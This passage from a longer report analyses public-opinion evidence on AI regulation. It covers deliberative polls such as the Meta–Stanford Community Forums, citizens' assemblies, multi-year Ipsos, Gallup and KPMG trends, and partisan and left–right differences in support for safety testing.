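Respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favor convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each argument against. The most effective objection was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. Afterward, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

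Many supporters had accepted some of the case against testing. In the sample, 83% found the first argument in favor convincing and 60% found the objection that caution would hurt innovation convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. Only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable" on a scale from 0 to 10, so at least 9% of the sample favored it without rating it that highly.

This is some of the best evidence that Americans would let a regulator block a release. Verasight asked about blocking in a case where officials had already found a risk, while these respondents knew who would run the tests, what the tests would cover and what would happen to a program that failed. But the proposal concerned software for banks, employers and insurers, not frontier models. The Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters came closer to frontier AI, and the program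 reports that they favored an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects.

Respondents gave their view of the testing proposal only once, after the arguments, so the survey cannot show whether the arguments raised or lowered support. The arguments also may not have been equally vivid. Those in favor described real cases, including a state system that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, while those against named no patient or business that testing would harm. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that experts from both sides had reviewed the text. It also reports that 78% favored government audits of programs already in use.

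### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll measures people's opinions before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI with Meta, which calls them Community Forums. The first on generative AI took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

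YouGov recruited people for this forum from its opt-in panels and weighted the results, whereas deliberative polls normally start with a random sample. It gave a first survey to 16,344 people, about 4,000 in each country, and asked whether they would like to join an online discussion. About a third said yes. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to the forum and set aside another 1,502 as a control group, who would answer both surveys without taking part.

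Participants received briefing materials, checked by an outside advisory committee, that gave background and arguments for and against each proposal. Over a weekend, people in each country met in small groups by video and discussed the proposals in their own language. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue to speak, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was rude. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all the groups. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, effective automated moderation would make it more realistic to involve far more people.

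Finally, the participants and the control group answered the survey again. In total, 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls completed the process.

Researchers need the control group because opinions can change between two surveys for reasons other than the forum. News stories may influence people, or the first survey may start them thinking about the topic. If the participants' average falls by 1 point and the controls' average falls by 0.4, researchers can attribute only the remaining 0.6 to the forum.

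### One proposal from the first survey to the second

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". Respondents rated it from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more support. The last column of the table shows how much more the participants' average changed than the controls'. Chang and colleagues calculated this difference from unrounded figures.

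| Country | Participants, before | Participants, after | Controls, before | Controls, after | Change beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | 5.75 | 5.85 | −1.15 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | 5.07 | 4.85 | −0.49 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | 4.43 | 3.98 | −0.46 |

In the United States, the participants' average fell by 0.96 points. The control group, which had no discussion, started at almost the same level and fell by 0.37 points, so about 0.6 points of the participants' drop can be attributed to the forum. The share of participants who opposed the proposal rose from 36% to 52%, partly because fewer people answered "don't know".

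German participants' opinions shifted almost as much as Brazilian participants' did. But opinions in the German control group shifted about half that much, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. Without the control groups, the forum would have appeared to have nearly the same effect in both countries.

But the comparison is weaker than a true experiment. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In Brazil they did, with the controls starting 0.67 points more favorable to the proposal.

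This was also one of the largest changes in the forum. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, and the two groups' changes differed significantly in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum changed some opinions, but most stayed roughly the same. Chang and colleagues argue that these stable opinions also deserve attention, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

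### What participants wanted companies to disclose

People who objected to the secret use of their conversations did not want to ban all use of them. When the proposal required companies to inform users and let them see and delete their chat history, support was 67–78% before the forum and 78–88% afterwards. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the average rating rose significantly more among participants than among controls.

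Discussion moved participants towards a less demanding rule on how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a machine. The share who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. Most of those who changed their minds seem to have switched to occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. Participants agreed on the principle of disclosure both before and after the discussion, and only 3% to 5% wanted no notice at all after the forum.

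An ordinary poll could easily have missed the large shift in opinion over the form of the rule. If people had been asked only whether chatbots should identify themselves, nearly everyone would have agreed in both surveys. Opinion on testing frontier models may be similar, with firm support for the principle and less settled views on how long tests should take or who should run them.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose after the discussions, by 4 to 5 points in Brazil, Germany and the United States and by 9 points in Spain. But participants became less willing to let companies use their data secretly, so a better opinion of AI did not make them want fewer limits on it.

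### Later forums on AI agents and wearable devices

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. It covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Nearly 900 people took part and 1,033 served as controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

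The participants considered 19 proposals. They preferred to choose actively whether an agent would remember their behavior and wanted agents to be open about the tasks they had completed. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, also reports that people were less comfortable with agents acting on their own if users could not see what was happening. In several countries, discussion again made participants more positive about AI, and more of them started using it. In Turkey, use rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

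Surveys find much more enthusiasm for AI in these countries than in Germany or the United States, yet the participants wanted similar protections. People there who like AI evidently don't want it to act without their knowledge.

In November 2025, Stanford ran a forum on AI agents with six companies: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. 503 people in the United States and India took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action.

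This form of human control lets the user check each action, but it is not independent oversight because the company would design the check. An approval button might stop an agent from making a bad payment, but specialists would still have to test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

In another Stanford deliberative poll, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The topics included the legal duties of AI developers, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the margin of error for the Colorado group would be about ±14 points, so the poll could detect only very large differences between the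 state and the country.

### Did countries move closer together?

Participants' average ratings in the four countries with enough data were closer together overall after the 2023 forum. Across the 36 proposals, the gap between the highest and lowest country averages fell from a mean of 1.12 points before the forum to 0.97 afterwards. The gap narrowed on 24 proposals and widened on 12. Among controls, the mean gap grew slightly, from 0.87 to 0.92.

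Participants' opinions therefore differed a little less between countries after the discussion. But the gap between countries had started wider among participants than among the controls, who discussed nothing, and after the weekend it was still about as wide as theirs. Some of the narrowing may be unusual first answers returning to a more typical level.

The gap between countries shrank most on whether chatbots should draw on the views of international organisations even when these conflict with national ones. It fell from 1.52 points to 0.60, mainly because Brazilians became less enthusiastic. On the secret use of past conversations, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.11, although all four countries moved towards opposition. Germany was the most opposed both before and after discussion.

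In 2025, Stanford and Meta asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians to discuss wearable devices with AI, such as smart glasses that can record their surroundings. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports strong support in both countries for letting users control data collection, but disagreement over who should make the rules. American participants preferred to leave most decisions to individuals, and to employers and schools on their own premises. Indian participants slightly preferred the government to decide the rules for public spaces and also saw a significant role for it in workplaces and schools.

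The result is consistent with surveys showing high trust in government in India. It also suggests that people in different countries can agree on a protection after discussion and still disagree about which institution should enforce it.

### Company sponsors and volunteer participants

Companies strongly influence these forums because they help decide what people discuss. Meta chose the four countries for 2023, all of which have many Meta users. The proposals were about how chatbots should treat their users, including whether they could tell offensive jokes or form romantic relationships. None of the 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared was about whether an outside body should test a model before release. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the companies behind the 2025 forum sought public views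 on questions that "the AI industry is considering". Such a list is less likely to include questions that the industry would prefer to avoid.

The sponsor can also choose what to emphasize when reporting the results. Stanford's summary of the 2024 forum gives priority to transparency, consent and data security. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* emphasizes that the public "supports a vision for personalized AI", and mentions transparency and user controls as conditions. Both descriptions fit the results, but a reader of Meta's version would get a better impression of the company's plans.

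In response to the charge of bias, Meta says that working with Stanford helps reduce it, and promises regular updates on how each forum affects its decisions. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company publishes the results so that governments, researchers and other companies can use them. Academics and non-profit groups checked the 2025 forum's briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

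These are good safeguards against slanted information, and the participants did reject some things that would suit Meta, such as using people's conversations without telling them. But a balanced briefing does not broaden a narrow question. One of the reviewers, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into AI, was also a partner in the forum, as its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains. The problem extends beyond Meta. A paper by Malkin and Alnemr, described by the Living Library, examines why deliberative projects driven by big technology companies were commissioned, what they covered and what came of them.

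The second weakness is that participants choose to take part. In 2023, only 9.4% of the people who answered the first survey took part, though Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and say the results apply to each country's population. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, a much larger share than in Ipsos's random sample of Americans two years later. YouGov's weights did not correct for this.

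This bias probably makes the forums understate the demand for limits. Chang and colleagues found that where users and non-users of chatbots disagreed, non-users were generally more cautious. These gaps usually narrowed during the discussions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

People can also drop out between the surveys. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports on a national deliberative poll in which 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the second survey. If those who found the discussion unpersuasive were the most likely to leave, the measured change in opinion would be too large.

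Two surveys also don't show whether a change lasts. In 2023 the second survey came after the forum, while the experts' answers were still fresh in participants' minds. The participants then went back to their usual news and conversations, and some may have returned to their old opinions. A third survey six months later would help settle this, especially if the control group answered it too. For a government deciding whether the public would accept a testing law, lasting opinions matter more than the opinions people hold at the end of a weekend.

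### Global Dialogues and citizens' assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs its own online surveys of people around the world about AI, called Global Dialogues, which reach more countries but involve less discussion. It publishes the data. When it announced a round on AI agents, it asked what limits agents should have and how to balance convenience and speed against privacy and oversight.

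These questions are more about regulation than most of those in Meta's forums. However, the Dialogues have no control group to show how argument changes opinion, so they are better for finding out what people in many countries worry about than for testing whether people would still support a policy after debating it.

In a citizens' assembly, a small group meets to discuss a problem and writes its own proposals, so the organisers have less control over what it can recommend. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland formed an assembly on AI and produced 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines these with a survey of 734 residents. The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva and Demoscan (EPFL AI Center, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*).

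An assembly of forty people is too small to give reliable percentages. It is more useful for showing which rules ordinary people propose once they have had time to think. A larger survey could then measure support for those rules.

Some events with similar names do not involve a cross-section of the public. In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in Edinburgh, which led to a call for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Stakeholders have a professional or organisational interest in the subject, so their recommendations are not evidence of what the Scottish or British public wants.

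Campaigners want global citizens' assemblies. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the United Nations for a permanent "Citizens' Track", arguing that informed citizens across the world share many hopes and fears about AI. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The forums partly support the claim, since people in very different countries wanted transparency and control over their data. But Americans and Indians disagreed about the role of government, which suggests that a global assembly would find it harder to agree on a regulator than on its concerns about AI.

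*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly on how fast frontier AI should develop, a question the company forums left out. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments. That would remove the sponsors' influence over the agenda, but somebody would still have to pay for the assembly, select its members and choose the experts who brief them. Members would also need to hear about the possible downsides of slower development before the assembly could show whether people still support a slowdown after discussing it.

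## Changes in opinion from 2022 to 2026

Pollsters measure how opinions change over several years by asking new samples the same question. The Ipsos AI Monitor has done this in five rounds since late 2021, but most of its questions are about feelings and expectations. Most of the evidence on whether people have come to want more oversight comes from other surveys, which have only two rounds each.

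### A jump in nervousness, then little change

Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that 39% of people felt nervous about products and services using AI. Eighteen months later the figure was 52%, and Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* noted that no other AI measure in the survey had risen as much. The average has stayed between 50% and 53% since.

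| Round | Interviews | Countries | Nervous | Excited | Expect AI to change their daily life profoundly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nov–Dec 2021 | 28 | 39% | – | 60% |
| 2023 | May–June 2023 | 31 | 52% | 54% | 66% |
| 2024 | April–May 2024 | 32 | 50% | 53% | 66% |
| 2025 | March–April 2025 | 30 | 53% | 52% | 67% |
| 2026 | 2026 | 32 | 50% | 51% | 66% |

Ipsos attributes the jump to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and concludes that attitudes have not shifted much since. The timing fits, but the open letter calling for a pause and a great deal of other news about AI also appeared between the first two rounds. Two surveys eighteen months apart cannot show how much of the change came from using chatbots and how much from reading warnings about them.

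Part of the jump may also reflect a change in what people thought the question was about. The first round described AI as "computers and robots" doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. In 2021 that might have suggested a factory robot or a voice assistant, but by mid-2023 many people would have thought of a chatbot that writes essays. Someone who was calm about robots and voice assistants but nervous about chatbots could have answered differently each time without changing their mind about any of them.

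The lack of change after 2023 is more surprising, because many more people were using AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use almost doubled across the countries it covers, from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. If using AI had mainly reassured people or mainly alarmed them, average nervousness should have changed noticeably. It may have reassured some people and alarmed others, leaving the average about the same.

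### How a changing list of countries creates a trend

The Ipsos average gives every country the same weight, whatever its population, and the list of countries changes from round to round. This can produce a trend when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 28 countries average 52% on some question, and that the pollster then adds four countries that average 75%. The new average is

(28 × 52% + 4 × 75%) / 32 = 54.9%

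If the two rounds include different countries, the overall result could rise by 3 points even though opinion hadn't changed in any country. Comparing only the countries that took part in both rounds avoids this problem.

The headline figure rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023. Ipsos calculated a rise of 12 points across 24 countries that were in both surveys, so changes in the list of countries explain little of the increase. Those 24 appear to exclude India, where Ipsos had moved from online interviews to mostly face-to-face ones, so that change probably doesn't explain the increase either.

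The evidence for a small fall a year later is weaker. Average nervousness dropped from 52% to 50%, but the later survey added China, where only 34% of respondents were nervous. In the country results in Ipsos (2024), the average for the 30 countries surveyed in both years fell by only about 1 point, from 51.9% to 51.0%.

Including China was probably enough to change whether excitement or nervousness about AI was more common in 2025. Carmichael (2025), in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, reported that 53% of people in 30 countries were nervous and 52% were excited. Stanford HAI reported 52% nervous and 53% excited, but it also had results for China, which Ipsos had supplied separately. China is among the most excited and least nervous countries in the series. Comparing one source's figure for 2024 with the other's for 2025 could show a rise in nervousness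 of either 2 or 3 points.

### Countries that moved in different directions

The flat average since 2023 also hides differences between countries. The table shows results for six of them in the first three rounds. "More benefits" is the share who agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

| Country | Nervous, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | More benefits, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
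|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 50% | 65% | 64% | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 49% | 31% | 37% | 41% |
| India | 53% | 58% | 51% | 71% | 65% | 62% |
| Italy | 26% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 25% | 42% | 52% | 48% |
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 35% | 37% | 39% |

Small changes in a single country are weak evidence that opinion shifted. The 2024 round had about 740 respondents per country on average, and with samples of that size, a change between two rounds has a margin of error of about ±5 points.

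Nervousness about AI almost doubled in Italy between the first two survey rounds but hardly changed in Japan. ChatGPT reached both countries, so its arrival alone can't explain the difference, which may be due to national news coverage or politics.

In most countries, nervousness about AI and belief in its benefits both rose between the 2022 and 2024 survey rounds. Nervousness rose in 24 of the 26 countries that took part in both rounds. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose in 18 of them, and by about 3 percentage points on average across all 26. People in France became much more nervous about AI and also more convinced that it was useful.

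In India, by contrast, the figure for benefits fell from 71% to 62%, though the change of interview method may account for some of the drop. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country according to Stanford HAI, while excitement rose by 2 points.

Stanford HAI also reports that the international average for "more benefits" rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The report gives the change since 2022 for four countries. Adding those changes to the 2022 figures puts the 2025 levels at about 49% in Germany (up 2 points from 2024), 41% in France (unchanged), 87% in China (up 4 points) and 43% in Britain (down 3 points). Either other countries gained much more or the two averages are not quite comparable, so the rise in the average is weak evidence of growing optimism.

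In Britain, the early gain has since disappeared. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI has fallen back to 38%, the same as in the first round. Excitement dropped from 37% to 29% in a single year, which is too large a fall to be chance. Nervousness has stayed high throughout, with 62% of Britons nervous in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2023.

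Ipsos suggests that Britons may feel AI is not living up to the hype, noting that only 35% think it has profoundly changed their lives. But that figure was 33% in the first round, so it can't explain why enthusiasm rose and then fell. Another possible explanation is fear for jobs. In the 2026 survey, 56% of Britons expected AI to make the job market worse and 14% expected AI to improve it.

### The starting year matters in the United States

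Concern also jumped early in the United States, where the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The sharp rise since 2025 returned the figure to about its 2023 level, so the trend depends on the year in which a comparison starts.

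The starting year makes less difference among adults aged 18 to 29. The share of them who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They had been less negative about AI than the country as a whole and are now more negative. They make up about a fifth of American adults, and the national figure ended where it began, so older adults must have become less negative by roughly 5 points over the same three years.

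Expected job losses probably help explain the change in opinion. Three-quarters of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 62% a year earlier. Lack of familiarity does not explain the change, since the share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

The share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly also fell, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Among those under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. These figures do not measure support for outside checks on companies.

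### Has support for oversight changed?

The best long-term comparison comes from KPMG and the University of Melbourne, whose latest survey included 17 countries also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In these countries, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. Over the same period, people came to trust AI less and worry about it more, and fewer thought its benefits outweighed its risks.

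Average demand for AI regulation seems to have stayed the same for more than two years, even as worry about AI grew. In the 17 countries, 71% wanted regulation in the latest round, the same share as in the October 2022 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite. This comparison assumes that the 2022 survey was the first round of the same study, which is very probable.

Most of the 71% wanted regulation before they could have used ChatGPT, and before most of them had any reason to think about frontier models. Their answers in 2022 must have been about AI as a whole, perhaps with face recognition or the use of personal data in mind, and the same may have been true two years later. Because their preference stayed the same through such a large change in the technology, it looks more like a general belief that powerful industries need rules than a judgement about particular safety practices.

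But opinions can change even when the overall percentage is stable. Some people may have turned against regulation while others began to support it, and someone who went from mild to strong support would count the same both times. People may also want stricter rules than before, but that would not show up in answers to a question about whether any regulation is needed.

Two shorter series also show little change. The British majority for regulation in YouGov's trade-off question hardly moved between September 2025 and February 2026. Agreement with mandatory disclosure of AI use, the only specific rule in the Ipsos series, was 79% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. In Britain, where excitement fell sharply, 85% agreed. However, disclosure is a mild demand, and neither series covers safety testing.

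The share of people who saw AI's benefits as greater than its risks fell in KPMG's surveys, while the share who saw them as greater than its drawbacks rose slightly in Ipsos's. The difference in wording could explain this. Ipsos asks about the "drawbacks" of products and services, which users might notice themselves, such as errors or loss of privacy. KPMG asks about "risks", which also include harm that has not happened yet. As AI products improved and warnings multiplied, people could reasonably have become more satisfied with the products and more worried about what might follow. The Ipsos series also began almost a year before KPMG's, so the two have different starting points.

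### Did the events of summer and autumn 2026 move opinion?

YouGov found growing worry about AI among Britons that September, after a week of warnings about the technology. The political dispute over slowing AI took place the same week, so the increase cannot be attributed to a single warning or incident. Worry may also fall again when the news turns to other subjects.

Annual surveys such as those by Ipsos and Gallup are poorly suited to showing whether opinion changed suddenly or gradually. An 8-point change from one year to the next may have come from one week of news or from twelve months of growing disappointment.

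Comparing different polls to fill the gap can produce a trend in either direction. American support for safety standards was 8 points higher in Quinnipiac's September poll than in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, which could be read as an effect of the summer's events. Opposition to superintelligence seems to have fallen, from 64% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey (counting those who would wait for proof of safety) to "over half" of voters a year later. The questions differed in both cases, and the wording could easily produce gaps of this size.

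Repeating YouGov's question on regulation might miss a real effect, because so few Britons chose free development in February that hardly anyone was left to persuade apart from the undecided. Questions that divide people more evenly, such as the AI Policy Institute's choice between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful systems, would detect a change more easily. Asking that question again with the same wording and the same kind of sample would show whether the incidents had made Americans want stricter measures or only made them more worried.

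## Left, right and party support in different democracies

National support for AI rules can stay the same while a country's parties grow further apart. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on specific safety rules but disagree about whether AI is developing too fast and whether the government is doing enough. Elsewhere, how much left and right differ depends heavily on the question.

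### American voters on specific rules

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety testing before release. An off switch for the most powerful systems was supported by 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, while 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

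The institute calls these differences negligible, but its sample, which included about 339 Republicans, is too small to establish that. If it included about as many Democrats, the gap between the parties on testing has a margin of error of roughly ±9 points after weighting, so either party could in fact be more supportive. The gap on formal review of advanced models before release also varies between polls. In the June report, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported such a review, while in an AI Policy Institute result reported in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, the figures were 76% and 64%. These results are better evidence that majorities in both parties support review than that the majorities are equal.

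Other polls have found agreement between the parties on regulating AI in general. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulation. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. The researchers found no partisan divide, though they had expected one because the parties usually differ on regulating business, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

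Partisans may care more about the reason given for a rule than about the rule itself. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were 9 points more supportive than Democrats of national-security testing and 11 points more supportive of export controls on AI. Democrats were 6 points more supportive of government-led safety standards and of coordinating standards with allies. Only the export-control gap exceeds the margin of error, and only slightly, but all four gaps fit the parties' usual concerns.

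### Where American partisans disagree

The gaps are much wider on some other questions.

| Source | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Support mandatory testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Support an off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
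| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |

Few Republicans in the Annenberg survey seemed to want less regulation. Only 9% thought the government had done too much, almost the same as the 8% of Democrats. The parties differed more on whether it had done about the right amount, which 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats thought it had. The gap in the share answering "too little" was about as wide in the center's spring survey, when 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans gave that answer.

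Republicans' greater satisfaction may have more to do with Trump than with AI. The question was about "the government", which Trump leads, so people who approve of him have a reason to defend its record. The same loyalty could explain why Republicans trust the United States more as a regulator. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties differed on regulation even though they were equally concerned about AI. If loyalty to the president is the main cause, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

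The AP-NORC poll's question about the pace of AI did not mention the government, so loyalty explains the answers less fully there. Democrats may have more objections to fast development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Democrats gave more importance to limiting environmental harm, while Republicans gave more to economic growth and competition with countries like China. The Annenberg survey found that 69% of Democrats opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 54% of Republicans. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and protecting workers.

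Competition with China is the issue most likely to turn these differences into a dispute over safety rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, majorities of every group preferred careful development, but Republicans and conservatives were more willing than Democrats and liberals to forge ahead (Balara, 2025).

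### Left and right in Europe and other democracies

In the SCOaPP-11 survey, left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules for AI at work than right-wing respondents did, though the effect on jobs mattered more than ideology. Sacchi and Buzzelli see an opportunity for left-wing parties to win support for regulation that protects workers, because radical-right voters responded to job losses as strongly as anyone else.

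Left and right have argued about employers' freedom for more than a century, so their disagreement over AI in the workplace is not surprising. The same people might agree about testing a model that could help someone build a weapon. The finding is therefore good evidence of a divide over labor rules but weak evidence of one over frontier AI.

In 15 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI. In Spain, 45% of people on the right trusted it, compared with 21% on the left. In Australia, the shares were 53% on the right and 15% on the left. In some countries, people on the left were more likely to trust the European Union. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left did, compared with 61% on the right.

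Like Pew's other results on trust in regulators, these gaps probably reflect general opinions of the EU and of Trump, who had returned to office by then, more than opinions about AI rules. A Spanish conservative who trusts the US to regulate AI may want strict rules or hardly any. In Germany, 43% of people with a favorable view of the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. If the EU proposed a testing law, some people who favor the party might oppose it because the EU would enforce it, even if they wanted the tests.

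The pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries about AI's effects. Tibor Dessewffy, writing in Social Europe, reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful. Positive and neutral answers were more common among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. Dessewffy concludes that left-wing hostility to AI is mainly American and British.

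Even in those two countries, the left is not much more negative about AI than the public as a whole. If the 57% comes from the same question as the national figures, progressives were more negative than the national average by at most 7 points in the United States and 11 points in Britain. The gap was also small in the Annenberg survey, where 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years.

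Dessewffy suggests that continental Europeans are less hostile to AI because they have seen fewer job losses from it and less conflict over data centers. In the United States, 63% thought a data center next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in the European countries. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between countries, but it does not explain why the American and British left is more hostile than the right, since both sides in each country live with the same data centers.

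The Mandate figures also concern AI's effects, not the rules people want. YouGov's surveys found that a country's opinion of AI was a poor guide to its support for regulation, and the same may be true of parties. Spanish progressives, for example, could be relaxed about AI and still want independent experts to test it.

### Why ideology matters in some studies and not in others

Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology predicted neither support for AI regulation nor the kind of regulation people preferred. They classified respondents by averaging their answers to three questions, about income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities. After allowing for differences in age, education and other traits, people on the left scored 0.09 points higher than the center on a 7-point scale of support for regulation, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower.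 Neither difference was statistically significant. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk, almost five times the gap between left and right.

This calculation may understate the role of ideology because it also adjusts for how risky people think AI is and how much they trust technology firms. If people on the left want more regulation because they trust these firms less, that part of the difference would not count as an effect of ideology. However, Lundgren and Tallberg made no such adjustments when they compared how people on the left and right chose between proposals. They had predicted that the left would more strongly prefer government rules to company rules, but found only limited support for this.

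The result is compatible with SCOaPP-11 because the two surveys asked about different things. People on the left and right can agree that AI requires regulation and still disagree about how strict it should be when companies replace workers. The choice of countries may also contribute, since Lundgren and Tallberg combined seven countries, including China and India, and opposite patterns in different countries could cancel out. But both surveys included Germany, Britain and the United States, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

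The studies also measure political views in different ways. Pew asks people to place themselves on a left–right scale, while the American polls record which party they identify with. Americans who want more equal incomes and more public ownership could count as left-wing in Lundgren and Tallberg's study and still vote Republican because of immigration or religion. If they defend Trump's record on AI, a partisan difference will show up in the party polls but not in an index of economic opinions.

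Views did differ by party in another survey of Germans and Americans, reported in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Supporters of Germany's Green Party and of the Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor all four forms of AI moderation the survey covered, which included making AI output safer and less biased. According to the paper, this matches what the parties' leaders say. But the survey cannot show whether voters learned these views from their leaders or chose a party that already shared them.

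### Would agreement survive a dispute between the parties?

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken over the two days after Trump's remarks on 14 September 2026. Asked whether they gave priority to safety or innovation in AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. Among Republicans, 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% of Republicans chose safety while believing that he favored innovation.

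Republicans had not simply adopted what they took to be Trump's position, but many may not have heard his remarks yet. On his handling of AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. The poll also did not ask about a rule that he opposed, and a loyal Republican can choose safety as a general priority much more easily than support a testing law that the president has promised to veto.

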